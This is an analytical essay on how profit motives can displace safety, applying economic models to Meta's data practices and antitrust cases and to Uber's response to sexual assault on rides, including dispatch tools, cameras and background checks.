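# Commercial incentives and safety in consumer technology, from social media and labour apps to frontier AI

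## What it means for profit to displace safety

Companies that run social networks, ride-hailing and delivery apps, and AI chatbots often face choices that affect both their income and somebody's risk of harm. A commercial incentive is the effect such a choice is expected to have on a company's revenue, costs or market value. Safety means preventing harm to users, workers or third parties from a product's normal use, misuse or failure. Critics say that when the two conflict, these companies tend to put profit first. They now say the same of frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

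The companies deny that profit displaces safety, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, has argued that neglecting safety would hurt the business. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021) that Facebook had "paid for its immense profits with our safety and security". Zuckerberg had answered that charge two months earlier, after Haugen made it in the Senate. As The Guardian reported in *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims*, he called the idea that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical" because the company depends on advertising and advertisers do not want their ads beside such content. In February 2026 he made a broader version of the argument to a Los Angeles jury, in a suit accusing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram,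 of designing Instagram to addict children. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he testified that people who do not feel safe in a community eventually leave for another one.

Markets do often reward safety, so a profit motive proves nothing by itself. Displacement is a narrower thing, and a critic has to show it case by case. It occurs when a company knows of a harm, has a measure that would reduce it, and drops, weakens or delays that measure for commercial reasons. Four questions test for it:

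1. Did the company know of the harm?
2. Did it have a measure that worked?
3. Did it drop, weaken or delay the measure?
4. Was the reason commercial, and not privacy, free expression or feasibility?

Profit has displaced safety only if all four answers are yes. This demanding standard excludes some bad conduct. A company that never looks for a harm cannot know of it, so it does not meet the definition, even though it may benefit from not knowing.

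Motive is usually the hardest part to establish. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer raised Instagram's beauty filters. Experts Meta had hired affirmed that the filters contributed to body-image problems among young girls, but Zuckerberg declined to remove them, calling removal "paternalistic". He testified that the company let people use the filters so they could express themselves as they wished, but chose not to recommend them. The lawyer argued that Meta kept the filters because they made the app more alluring. It looks fairly clear that Meta knew about the harm, but not why it kept the filters. A fair test of motive is whether the company would have made the same choice if removing them had not reduced usage at all, and testimony given years later is poor evidence of that.

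### Why a profit-seeking firm may supply too little safety

Economists have several explanations for why a firm might spend less on safety than is best for society, and none of them assumes bad intent. The simplest is the externality, a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. If a delivery rider in a hurry knocks down a pedestrian, the injury falls on the pedestrian rather than on the restaurant's customer or the app company. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the problem formally. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm the accident does. The best outcome for society is the lowest possible total of x + p(x)h. A firm that pays for care but not for harm considers only x, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing.

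When the harm falls on a firm's own customers, though, the firm can have reason to prevent it even without liability. Shavell points out that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous one, which leads the firm to take the right amount of care. This is the sound part of Zuckerberg's argument, but it depends on how much customers know about the risks.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when buyers know too little about quality. Suppose that the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then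 has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so buyers refuse. The same happens at every other price, and no cars are sold. Real markets seldom collapse completely, but when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality still goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it. A parent choosing between two apps cannot inspect their recommendation systems, so a company that quietly improves its own may win few customers by it.

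Even informed customers may not get the safety they want. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that prices don't reflect how much a monopoly's inframarginal consumers, who would buy anyway, value quality. The firm responds instead to marginal consumers, who are close to leaving. For example, a social network's most committed members might badly want protection from harassment, while its marginal members mainly want entertainment. Only the marginal members' choices would affect revenue, so the company would have reason to build for them.

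The law is supposed to close such gaps by making firms pay for harm, but it closes them only in part. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell lets q stand for the probability that a victim sues and y for the firm's assets. The firm now minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

and behaves as if the harm were only q times h, or q times y where the harm exceeds its assets. Shavell notes that suits are least likely where harm is hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many people, with health and environmental risks as the examples. A teenager's depression, to which a feed may or may not have contributed, seems to belong in the same class. Courts could in principle correct for missing suits by multiplying damages by 1/q, so that a firm facing suit one time in five would pay fivefold.

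### Engagement, lock-in and data extraction

These explanations apply to ladders and chemical plants as well as to apps, but consumer technology adds three features of its own. The first concerns engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured by time spent, clicks, replies or return visits. As MediaSmarts explains in *The social media industry*, ordinary posts typically earn a social network nothing; it makes money when people see ads, so more time on the site means more advertising to sell. A safety measure that reduces engagement therefore loses revenue, in addition to what it costs to run. One practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that "at Facebook, anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement". This is one person's recollection, and "anything" is surely too strong, but it expresses the worry clearly. *Algorithmic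 Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It models an advertising-funded platform and finds that the most profitable algorithm shows viewers some content whose direct value to them is negative, because exposure encourages creators to produce more. However, the model concerns the value of content, not physical or psychological harm.

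Lock-in is the set of costs, such as losing contacts or history, that keep users or workers from leaving a service they would otherwise leave. It weakens the threat of users leaving, on which Zuckerberg's argument depends. It also makes Spence's problem worse, because the preferences of people who cannot easily leave have little effect on revenue. The cost of leaving can come from other users as well as from the company. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with real payments among college students to estimate the welfare they got from TikTok and Instagram. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made students better off. The estimate turned negative once the researchers counted the cost that a popular platform imposes on people who stay off it, so continued use is weak evidence that users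 are content.

Data extraction means collecting more information about people than the service needs, because the information earns money. It creates risks such as leaks and unwanted profiling. It also strengthens the other incentives, since a company that knows its users better can hold and sell their attention more effectively. In the model by Chen and colleagues, what viewers privately know about their own tastes limits how much of their enjoyment the platform can turn into advertising revenue. A platform in that position has a motive to learn those tastes. Some safety measures also need data, however. A company cannot keep children off a service without learning something about users' ages, so a company that refuses to collect this information on privacy grounds may be sincere.

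### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a social network could add a feature that hides abusive messages and prevents $10m of harm a year. The feature would cost $1m a year to run and reduce usage revenue by $4m because people would spend less time on the network. Even if the company's whole $5m loss counted as a loss to society, society would still be $5m better off.

The company counts only the share of the harm that it bears. Suppose that share is 20%, through damages, departing users and bad publicity. Adopting the feature would save the company $2m of the $10m in avoided harm and cost it $5m, so it rejects the feature and is $3m better off. It would adopt the feature only if it bore more than 50% of the harm. In Shavell's terms, a 20% share could come from a one-in-five chance of a suit, or from even odds of a suit against a company whose assets cover 40% of the harm.

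Lost usage causes most of the problem. Without that $4m loss, the threshold would drop to 10%, and the same company, with the same 20% share, would adopt the feature. An ordinary manufacturer weighing the cost of a guard rail does not usually expect customers to use the product less because of it.

The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers. In practice, an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do, can quickly measure lost usage, while the $10m of harm may be little better than a guess. The example also covers only one year, and keeping users whom abuse would have driven away by the third year might turn the $4m loss into a gain. It ignores how users feel about the lost time, some of which they enjoyed and some of which they regret. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker. The practitioners in *Content Moderation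 Futures* describe company-wide growth targets that push individual teams to put growth ahead of safety. A manager under that pressure may never weigh the company's 20% share. Other managers will adopt a feature at a loss because they think it is right.

### What pushes the other way

Several forces increase the share of harm that a company bears or lower the cost of preventing it. Reputation is the most general. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counter uncertainty about quality, and observed that a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying products that carry the name. Advertisers can do the same on a larger scale. If they paid the imaginary network $2m more a year for cleaner surroundings, its threshold would fall from 50% to 30%. Competition gives unhappy users somewhere to go, but it also puts companies that delay at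 a disadvantage, which is the central mechanism in models of competing AI developers.

Liability works through the threat of damages, however incomplete, and regulation can act before anyone is hurt. In Shavell's 1983 model, neither is enough on its own. A regulator who cannot see how much harm each firm might do has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Using both usually works better, because a moderate standard sets a minimum and the fear of suits leads riskier firms to exceed it. If suits are very unlikely or firms' assets very small, liability adds nothing and regulation has to control the risk alone. Practitioners' complaints confirm that outside pressure has some effect, if not always the intended one. One practitioner said that much of moderation is about compliance, removing bad content because the company would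 otherwise get in trouble.

Staff can also press a company to be safer by refusing work, resigning or, like Haugen, testifying. They can demand higher pay for working somewhere dangerous, which is one of the incentives for safety that Rose (1990) describes in *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of American airlines. An airline that invests in safety may pay lower wages and insurance premiums and charge higher fares, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also imposes standards. Aviation is a useful comparison because accidents there are hard to hide. After the United States removed economic regulations on airlines in 1978, critics such as the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, whom McKenzie quotes in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, claimed that price competition was making flying more dangerous.

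Rose followed 35 large carriers from 1957 to 1986 and asked whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. The analysis controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions common to all airlines in a given year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures at the accident rates of the early 1980s. That estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which counts against the explanation that good managers deliver both profits and safety. The effect was strongest among the smaller of these carriers. Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely or because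 they could raise money more easily. The data also showed no rise in accident risk after deregulation.

So the critics were right that money affects safety but, on this evidence, wrong about deregulation. Rose found that airlines with more money had fewer accidents, which is a result about financial strain rather than the pursuit of profit. It applies more directly to a start-up short of cash than to a company as rich as Meta.

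Later work complicates even the link with strain. A Brigham Young University news release describes a study by Peter Madsen, a researcher there, of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, and each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its target, where a small saving might decide whether it met it. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet the target. If he is right, some of the harm from commercial pressure will involve no rejected proposal, and the four questions will not detect it.

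## Social networks paid for by advertising, 2004 to 2025: data and lock-in

Most social networks are free to use and rely on advertising for their income. Meta took $161bn from advertisers in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, brought an antitrust case against the company. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia uses evidence from the case to describe how Meta earns this money. The process begins when someone opens Facebook or Instagram and starts to scroll.

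Among the posts, the app leaves slots for ads. Advertisers bid for each slot in an automatic auction, and the price Meta accepts depends partly on the ad. The more relevant and engaging this particular person is likely to find it, the less Meta charges, since a dull ad may cause the person to put the phone down. Income over a year is roughly

hours of use × ads per hour × average price of an ad

Personal data mainly affects the price of ads. Suppose a shoe shop makes $20 on each sale. If it shows its ad to people at random and one in 1,000 buys, each showing is worth 2 cents. If the network can pick out people who have been looking at running shoes on other sites, and one in 200 of them buys, each showing is worth 10 cents, so the shop can bid up to five times as much. The network's share of that gain depends on how many other advertisers want the same people. According to testimony at the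 trial, most of Meta's projected revenue growth comes from making ads more relevant.

Advertising revenue depends on hours of use multiplied by ad prices, so if each rises by 10%, revenue rises by 21%. A company that knows its users well earns more from each extra hour they spend, and that hour produces more data about them. The same arithmetic applies to any AI chatbot that carries ads.

Data also helps Meta judge how many ads each person will tolerate. The company sets the share of posts that are ads separately for each user, and shows more ads to people it predicts will cut their use less. This is close to the problem Spence described, in which the customers least likely to leave have the least influence over quality. Judge James Boasberg, who decided the case, compared the practice to a cinema's student discount and found that it proved nothing about monopoly. The burden on users seems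 small. When Facebook removed all ads for an experimental group, those people spent only 7% more time on it. Meta relies partly on this small burden to defend personalised advertising, because relevant ads bother people less.

### Facebook's privacy promises

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking a series of promises about personal data. Its complaint alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had made public some information that users might have marked as private, such as their lists of friends, without warning them or asking their consent. Facebook had also told users that they could restrict information to friends, but apps that those friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations or paying a fine. The order, which became final in 2012, required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo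 an outside privacy assessment every two years for 20 years.

Apps could still collect data about their users' friends. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to gather Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data from their friends' profiles. Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that apps would lose this access, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year.

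The evidence of a breach is stronger than the evidence of harm. The UK Information Commissioner, who investigated the consultancy, concluded in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and reported some scepticism inside the firm about their reliability. Still, three of the four questions that test for displacement have clear answers. Facebook knew of the problem because the FTC had described it in a complaint, it had a remedy, and it delayed that remedy by a year. The fourth question, why it delayed, is harder to answer. Developers who have built products on a service can reasonably expect notice of a change, but their products also attracted people to Facebook, which gave the company a commercial reason to wait.

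In its second complaint, in July 2019, the FTC was more direct about motive, alleging that when developers broke Facebook's data rules, the company often decided whether to enforce them based on how much it gained financially from the arrangement. The FTC also alleged that Facebook collected phone numbers to help secure people's accounts, then used the numbers for advertising without saying so. If that is right, the commercial use undermined a safety measure by giving users a reason to avoid it. Facebook settled again, without admitting the allegations, for a $5bn penalty.

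The penalty was by far the largest any company had faced over privacy, and it equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The settlement also required Zuckerberg to personally certify the company's compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the business model and its incentives intact. The majority replied that the FTC would probably not have won as much in court.

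In 2023 the FTC proposed to go further and bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta challenged the agency's power to reopen the settlement. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's review (Mehrotra, 2024). The dispute was still going in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta argued that only the DC federal court could oversee the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

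In October 2026 a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25bn, in a state suit that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported that jurors had found 43,899,720 wilful violations of the state's consumer protection law, on matters that included hate speech and misinformation as well as data. Mathew's figure works out at about $570 per violation; the maximum of $5,000 would have brought the total to $219bn. According to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, the judge found that Zuckerberg knew users did not understand their privacy settings and exploited the confusion. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4bn, and its chief legal officer said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business" in the state.

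### What the data was worth

A change Apple made in April 2021 gives a better idea than penalties do of what a company gains from collecting data. Until then, iPhone apps could by default read an identifier that let companies match a person's activity across apps. Facebook could use it to learn, for example, that someone who saw a shoe ad later bought the shoes in the shop's app. Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for such tracking, and most people refused.

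In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's change would reduce the company's revenue by about $10bn that year. This was more than 8% of its 2021 revenue and twice the FTC's one-off penalty. The estimate has weaknesses. It was a forecast by a company that was publicly fighting Apple over the change, and TikTok was taking users from Meta at the same time. It also covers only data from outside Meta's apps, so it doesn't measure the value of what people do inside them. Meta's advertising revenue dipped slightly in 2022 and then grew to $161bn in 2024, which suggests that the company could do very well with less tracking than it had wanted.

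Responses to the prompt suggest that people will refuse tracking when refusing is free and takes one tap, but evidence in the antitrust trial suggests that hardly anyone will pay to avoid the ads that fund the service. European regulators require Meta to offer versions of Facebook and Instagram without ads, which cost €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps. Fewer than 0.01% of users have taken the offer. Both choices are real, so a company can cite either as evidence of what users want.

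### Why dissatisfied users stay

A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Network effects contribute to lock-in because people who leave lose contacts, which is a switching cost. Suppose 50 friends would all prefer a more private network. The first to move would find none of the others there, so each waits, and all 50 may stay where they are.

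The Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the biggest fall in public sentiment towards Facebook in the company's history. Yet an internal Meta study in the trial record found that sentiment had no significant and consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. The FTC argued that users were unhappy but had nowhere else to go. Boasberg thought the surveys mostly measured the tone of news coverage, much as people's opinion of an oil company is a poor measure of its oil. Neither reading gives much support to Zuckerberg's argument that people leave a service where they feel unsafe, because users either could not leave or did not change their view of the product enough to matter after a serious privacy failure.

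Network effects have probably weakened since then. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' content. Most of the rest went on short videos by strangers, chosen by AI to suit the viewer, which people can watch without having friends on the same app. Private messaging still requires friends to be on the same app, and it is now the main way people share things with friends on Meta's apps, so some of the old lock-in has moved to messaging.

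### Monopoly or competition for attention

In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan blames monopoly for the loss of privacy on Facebook. When Facebook was new, it competed with MySpace, then the leading network, partly on privacy. It limited membership to people with a university email address and promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends, but it retreated after protests. By June 2014, when MySpace was no longer a serious rival, Facebook announced that it would use people's activity on other sites to target ads. Srinivasan treats the loss of privacy as a price increase, because users of a free service provide data instead of money, and Facebook took more data once they had fewer alternatives.

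The sequence fits, but other things changed over the same years. Facebook became a listed company in 2012 and had to show investors that it could earn money on phones, and better advertising technology made data more valuable to everybody. Facebook also had privacy problems while it faced competition. It made the 2009 changes that the FTC complained about when MySpace was still large and Twitter, where posts were public by default, was growing quickly.

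In November 2025 Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. He thought the best evidence was an experiment by the economist John List, whom Meta had hired as an expert. List recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, which fell by about two-thirds. To see which apps people used instead, he divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of their time. A ratio above 1 means that an app gained more than its earlier share would predict. Among people who cut their Facebook use, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok and 2.1 for YouTube. India's ban on TikTok in 2020 offered a longer test. After nine months Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time on Facebook had not changed in an average of other countries weighted to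 resemble India.

Meta's share of time spent is about 30% when the market includes TikTok and YouTube. The ruling leaves Srinivasan's argument unresolved, because Boasberg asked whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025 and did not decide whether it had one earlier, when the changes Srinivasan describes took place. The FTC's three arguments that Meta had made its apps worse concerned the number of ads, user sentiment and the shortage of friends' posts. None concerned the amount of data Meta collects, so the court did not decide whether weaker competition had reduced users' privacy.

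The date is also the main issue on appeal. The FTC argues that no other court has made it prove a violation as of the time of judgment, as MLex reported in May in *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). In its August reply, Meta stressed how few friends' posts its users now see, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

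Many smaller companies do not seem to collect noticeably less data than dominant ones, which suggests that market power is not the main cause of data extraction. *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), an FTC staff report, examined nine companies, including Meta's Facebook and WhatsApp, YouTube, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Snap, Reddit and Discord. The staff found that the companies gathered large amounts of data about users and even non-users, bought some of it from data brokers, and could keep it indefinitely. Some did not delete everything when users asked. The staff blamed business models that reward collection. Discord objected that the report lumped together companies with very different models. The practices described in the report also date from around 2020. Even so, one company's dominance would not easily explain such a widespread pattern.

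Competition may even make some safety measures harder to adopt. One Meta executive testified that nearly every American already uses these apps, so the companies compete over "marginal time", the next free minute. When TikTok began to take more of that time, Meta added Reels, its own short videos. In a trial that withheld Reels from a control group, people who had it spent almost 50% more time on Instagram. Meta spent about $4bn on Reels in 2024. Reels carried fewer ads, so Meta also accepted lower advertising revenue in the short term to keep people's attention. Boasberg saw this as a company giving customers what they want. The experiments on collective traps by Bursztyn and colleagues give reason to doubt that time spent is a good measure of what people want.

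Breaking Meta up might then do little for safety, and could make caution more expensive. In the earlier example of a feature that hides abuse, $4m in lost use helped to put the threshold for adopting it at 50% of the harm. If a quarter of that use moves to a sister app that earns as much per hour, the owner of both apps loses only $3m, and the threshold falls to 40%. If the sister app then goes to another owner, the threshold returns to 50%. A rule that binds every company makes caution less expensive, because users cannot move to a competitor that ignores it. Apple's prompt worked somewhat like this, because no rival could keep tracking iPhone users without permission while Facebook had to ask.

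Competition could still protect privacy if enough people chose a network for its privacy. MeWe, one of the few apps that the FTC counted as a direct competitor of Facebook, has marketed itself as a private alternative without targeted ads, but Boasberg called it a minor player. People may care too little about privacy to switch, or they may care but stay because their friends are all on Facebook.

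## Passenger safety at Uber, 2012 to 2026

Ride-hailing companies sell journeys rather than attention. A passenger asks for a ride in an app, the company's software offers the trip to a nearby driver, and the company keeps part of the fare. Passengers will not wait long, so the company needs plenty of drivers on the road. It loses trips if a safety measure deters drivers or lengthens the wait. But an assault in a car is fairly easy to trace to the service, which in Shavell's model should make the company more careful.

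Executives at Uber, the largest ride-hailing company in the United States, have known of sexual misconduct on its rides since at least 2012, two years after its first trip. Much of what is public about their response comes from *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on sealed court records, internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied the same day in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025). She wrote that the internal messages were several years old and out of context, and that Uber had invested billions of dollars in safety.

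### Why drivers are contractors

Uber treats its US drivers as independent contractors, who are legally self-employed. Employers generally owe their employees a minimum wage, overtime, benefits and rest breaks, but owe contractors none of these. Uber, Lyft and the delivery apps valued this status enough to spend about $200m in 2020 on Proposition 22, a successful California ballot measure that kept their drivers contractors.

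When courts decide whether a driver is a contractor or an employee, they consider how much control the company has over the work as well as what the contract says. A company that dictates drivers' training and equipment looks more like an employer. Suppose a company has 100,000 drivers, and employing them would cost an extra $5,000 each a year, or $500m in total. Putting a $100 camera in every car would cost $10m once. If requiring the cameras raised the chance of losing the contractor model by two percentage points, that would add an expected cost of $10m every year.

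In a 2017 document on reducing sexual assault, quoted by Steel, Uber's staff wrote that the business model put "very specific constraints" on the training and interventions the company could impose. This is good evidence that Uber had a commercial reason to limit training, but there is little evidence of how many assaults more training would have prevented. The law can remove that reason. California's Proposition 22 required safety training that covered sexual misconduct, so companies there could insist on it without endangering drivers' status as independent contractors. Nilles says Uber has since begun to require such training across the United States.

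### What the 400,181 reports count

Steel found that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct from 2017 to 2022, or roughly one every eight minutes. Uber had published only 12,522 reports for the same period. Nilles told Steel that about 75% of the 400,181 concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. That leaves about 100,000 reports, eight times the number Uber published.

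Uber sorts reports into 21 categories, then audits and publishes those in the five most serious, which range from unwanted kissing to rape. The 400,181 reports cannot all be counted as assaults of this kind. Uber has not audited most of them, and some came from passengers who wanted a refund, so the total could be too high. It could also be too low, because many victims never complain.

Figures from Lyft, Uber's smaller rival, give a better idea of what makes up the gap between the two numbers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, included them in *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026). For 2021 and 2022, Lyft reported 1,752 incidents in the five most serious categories, 6,720 other sexual assaults and 68,651 cases of misconduct, which ranged from threats and indecent exposure to staring. Assaults of all kinds made up about 11% of the total. The same share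 of Uber's reports would be about 44,000 assaults. This is only a guess, since it assumes that the two companies' reports have a similar mix, but it suggests that Uber's published figure omits many assaults as well as many remarks.

Uber's main defence is that all of this is rare. Nilles gives 6.3 billion as the number of US trips over the six years, which produces these rates:

| Reports, 2017 to 2022 | Number | Frequency |
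|---|---|---|
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 1 in 16,000 trips |
| Without the 75% Uber calls less serious | about 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Five published categories | 12,522 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Non-consensual penetration only | 1,207 | 1 in 5.2 million |

These averages understate the risk for some passengers. Uber's own research found that assaults typically happened late at night and at weekends, after pickups near bars, and that drunk passengers were especially vulnerable.

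Uber also says in its *2021-2022 US Safety Report* that reports in the five categories fell by 44% per trip between 2017–18 and 2021–22. But the rate of reported non-consensual penetration, the gravest category, fell by only 6% between the first two reporting periods and then stayed level. Uber warns that years are hard to compare because the pandemic changed how people used the service. Nilles expects the rate of serious assaults from 2023 onwards to be below its 2017 level. Uber has told the GAO that its next report will appear by the end of 2026.

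### The dispatch tool

In 2016 Uber's data scientists concluded that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A presentation the next year described a model with 43 predictors, including passenger feedback about a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup. The model became a tool called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, which scores the risk of each pairing of driver and passenger. Uber's dispatch system uses that score along with distance and the number of drivers available. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the tool predicted 15% of sexual assaults on Uber's basic service. Uber had extended it across the United States by 2022, but according to a 2024 document, the system still dispatched trips it had identified as high-risk.

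Nilles replies that nobody can reliably predict an individual assault, and that refusing every late request from a bar would strand people, some of whom would drive drunk or walk home unsafely. A rough calculation partly supports her. If, for illustration, the riskiest 1% of trips accounted for that 15% of assaults, those trips would be 15 times as dangerous as average. Yet on the published figures, only about one in 33,000 of them would lead to a report of serious assault, so blocking them would leave about 33,000 passengers without a ride for each report avoided. Making passengers wait for a different driver, or warning them, would be much less disruptive. Steel found that Uber did not warn passengers about the factors it had linked to attacks.

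Uber estimates that the tool has reduced the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10%. So the company knew of the harm and had a measure that helped somewhat, but about four years passed between the test and the national rollout. Steel gives no clear reason for the gap. Development may have taken some of that time, and part of it fell during the pandemic. Without evidence of motive, the gap does not amount to displacement.

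### Drivers with complaints against them

A driver's record was one of the simplest predictors of incidents. A 2017 internal analysis found that incidents were 12 times more likely when a driver had earlier reports of sexual misconduct, according to a second Times investigation, published in Malaysia by The Star as *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*. Uber bars drivers for a serious assault if it can get a statement from the passenger or other evidence. Complaints it considers less serious, such as flirting, typically bring an automated warning, and employees do not usually investigate them. They also add to a tally of "notations", and Uber bars a driver who has three.

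A twelvefold risk is still small on any one trip, but it adds up over a year of driving. About two-thirds of the reports in the five categories concern drivers, or roughly one report for every 740,000 trips. Twelve times that rate is one in about 62,000. At that rate, someone who drove 3,000 trips in a year would have, very roughly, a 5% chance of a serious report.

Steel describes a case from Houston in December 2023 in which a woman reported that her driver had raped her. He had been accused twice before of making inappropriate comments. The ride should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours. Uber's system detected the detours and stops and contacted her automatically three times. She did not respond, and the trip stayed open until the driver ended it at 2.01 am. Uber's internal investigators later asked whether the company's "actions (or lack of actions)" were defensible.

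Uber defends its reluctance to bar drivers more readily on grounds of fairness. Nilles says many complaints are a single word or extremely vague, and others are false claims from people seeking refunds, so barring drivers too readily would cost innocent people their income. She adds that a bar or hotel would probably do nothing about a report of staring, whereas Uber records it. The fairness objection is serious, but Uber applies a stricter rule to its service for teenagers, whose drivers must have no reports of sexual misconduct. Extending that rule to every ride would mean fewer drivers and longer waits, so fairness to drivers and Uber's revenue both favour the looser rule, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

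In a letter to Uber's chief executive, the congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) summarised Times reporting that in many states Uber accepted drivers with convictions for assault, child abuse or stalking that were at least seven years old. She wrote that Uber limited the disqualifying offences to recruit more drivers and keep costs down. In June 2026, after sexual assault lawsuits, Uber announced stricter US background checks (Moon, 2026).

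### Cameras

Uber's record on cameras is more damaging. The company began exploring them as early as 2014, and found that the threat of monitoring could deter misconduct even when a camera was off. In 2017 Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, outlined a plan for cheap cameras that would record every trip by default. According to Steel, employees judged the plan feasible and cost-effective, and expected it to reduce misconduct and help drivers. Internal communications show that Uber decided not to require cameras, largely because doing so conflicted with its business model. Executives feared that compulsory recording could lead to drivers being reclassified as employees.

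Nilles told Steel in August 2025 that the decision had as much to do with practical challenges and privacy as with employment status. The Star reported in December that it was "mostly" about practicality and privacy. She did not deny in either case that employment status mattered. The privacy concern is reasonable, because passengers have private conversations in cars and the rules on consent to recording vary between states. Uber does let riders and drivers record audio, and drivers can record video on their phones.

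Evidence that compulsory cameras would work is encouraging but indirect. The GAO cites a 2013 study that found a threefold reduction in homicides of taxi drivers in cities that required cameras, compared with cities that did not. But those cameras protected drivers from passengers, largely against robbery. Still, Uber's own staff thought recording would help. On the fourth question, it is unusually clear that commercial reasons played a large part in Uber's choice, even if privacy did too.

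Uber opposed a 2025 Colorado bill that would have required ride recording, even though cameras imposed by the state should pose less risk to its contractor model than cameras imposed by Uber. The original text, *A Bill for an Act*, required companies to record every ride unless the rider or driver opted out. Lawmakers narrowed the bill, but Uber still said it would leave the state if it became law, Missoula Current reported. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, partly because he thought the recording provisions conflicted with state privacy law. He signed a milder version in June 2026. By then, two juries had found Uber liable for assaults by drivers, according to Westword's *After Vetoing Rideshare Safety Bill Last Year, Colorado Governor Changes Tune*. The new law requires regular safety training and background checks every six months, but riders and drivers have to opt in to recording, according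 to the Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation Network Company Consumer Protection* (2026). This will probably produce far fewer recordings than an opt-out rule, since most people leave defaults alone.

### Matching women with women

Uber found that pairing women passengers with women drivers made rides much safer for both. It introduced a version in Saudi Arabia in 2019, but delayed doing so in the United States. Internal communications described fears of a political backlash and of discrimination suits and other litigation, which Uber estimated could cost more than $100m. Leaders approved a US pilot for November 2024, then postponed it days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. An internal document said it was "not the right environment to launch".

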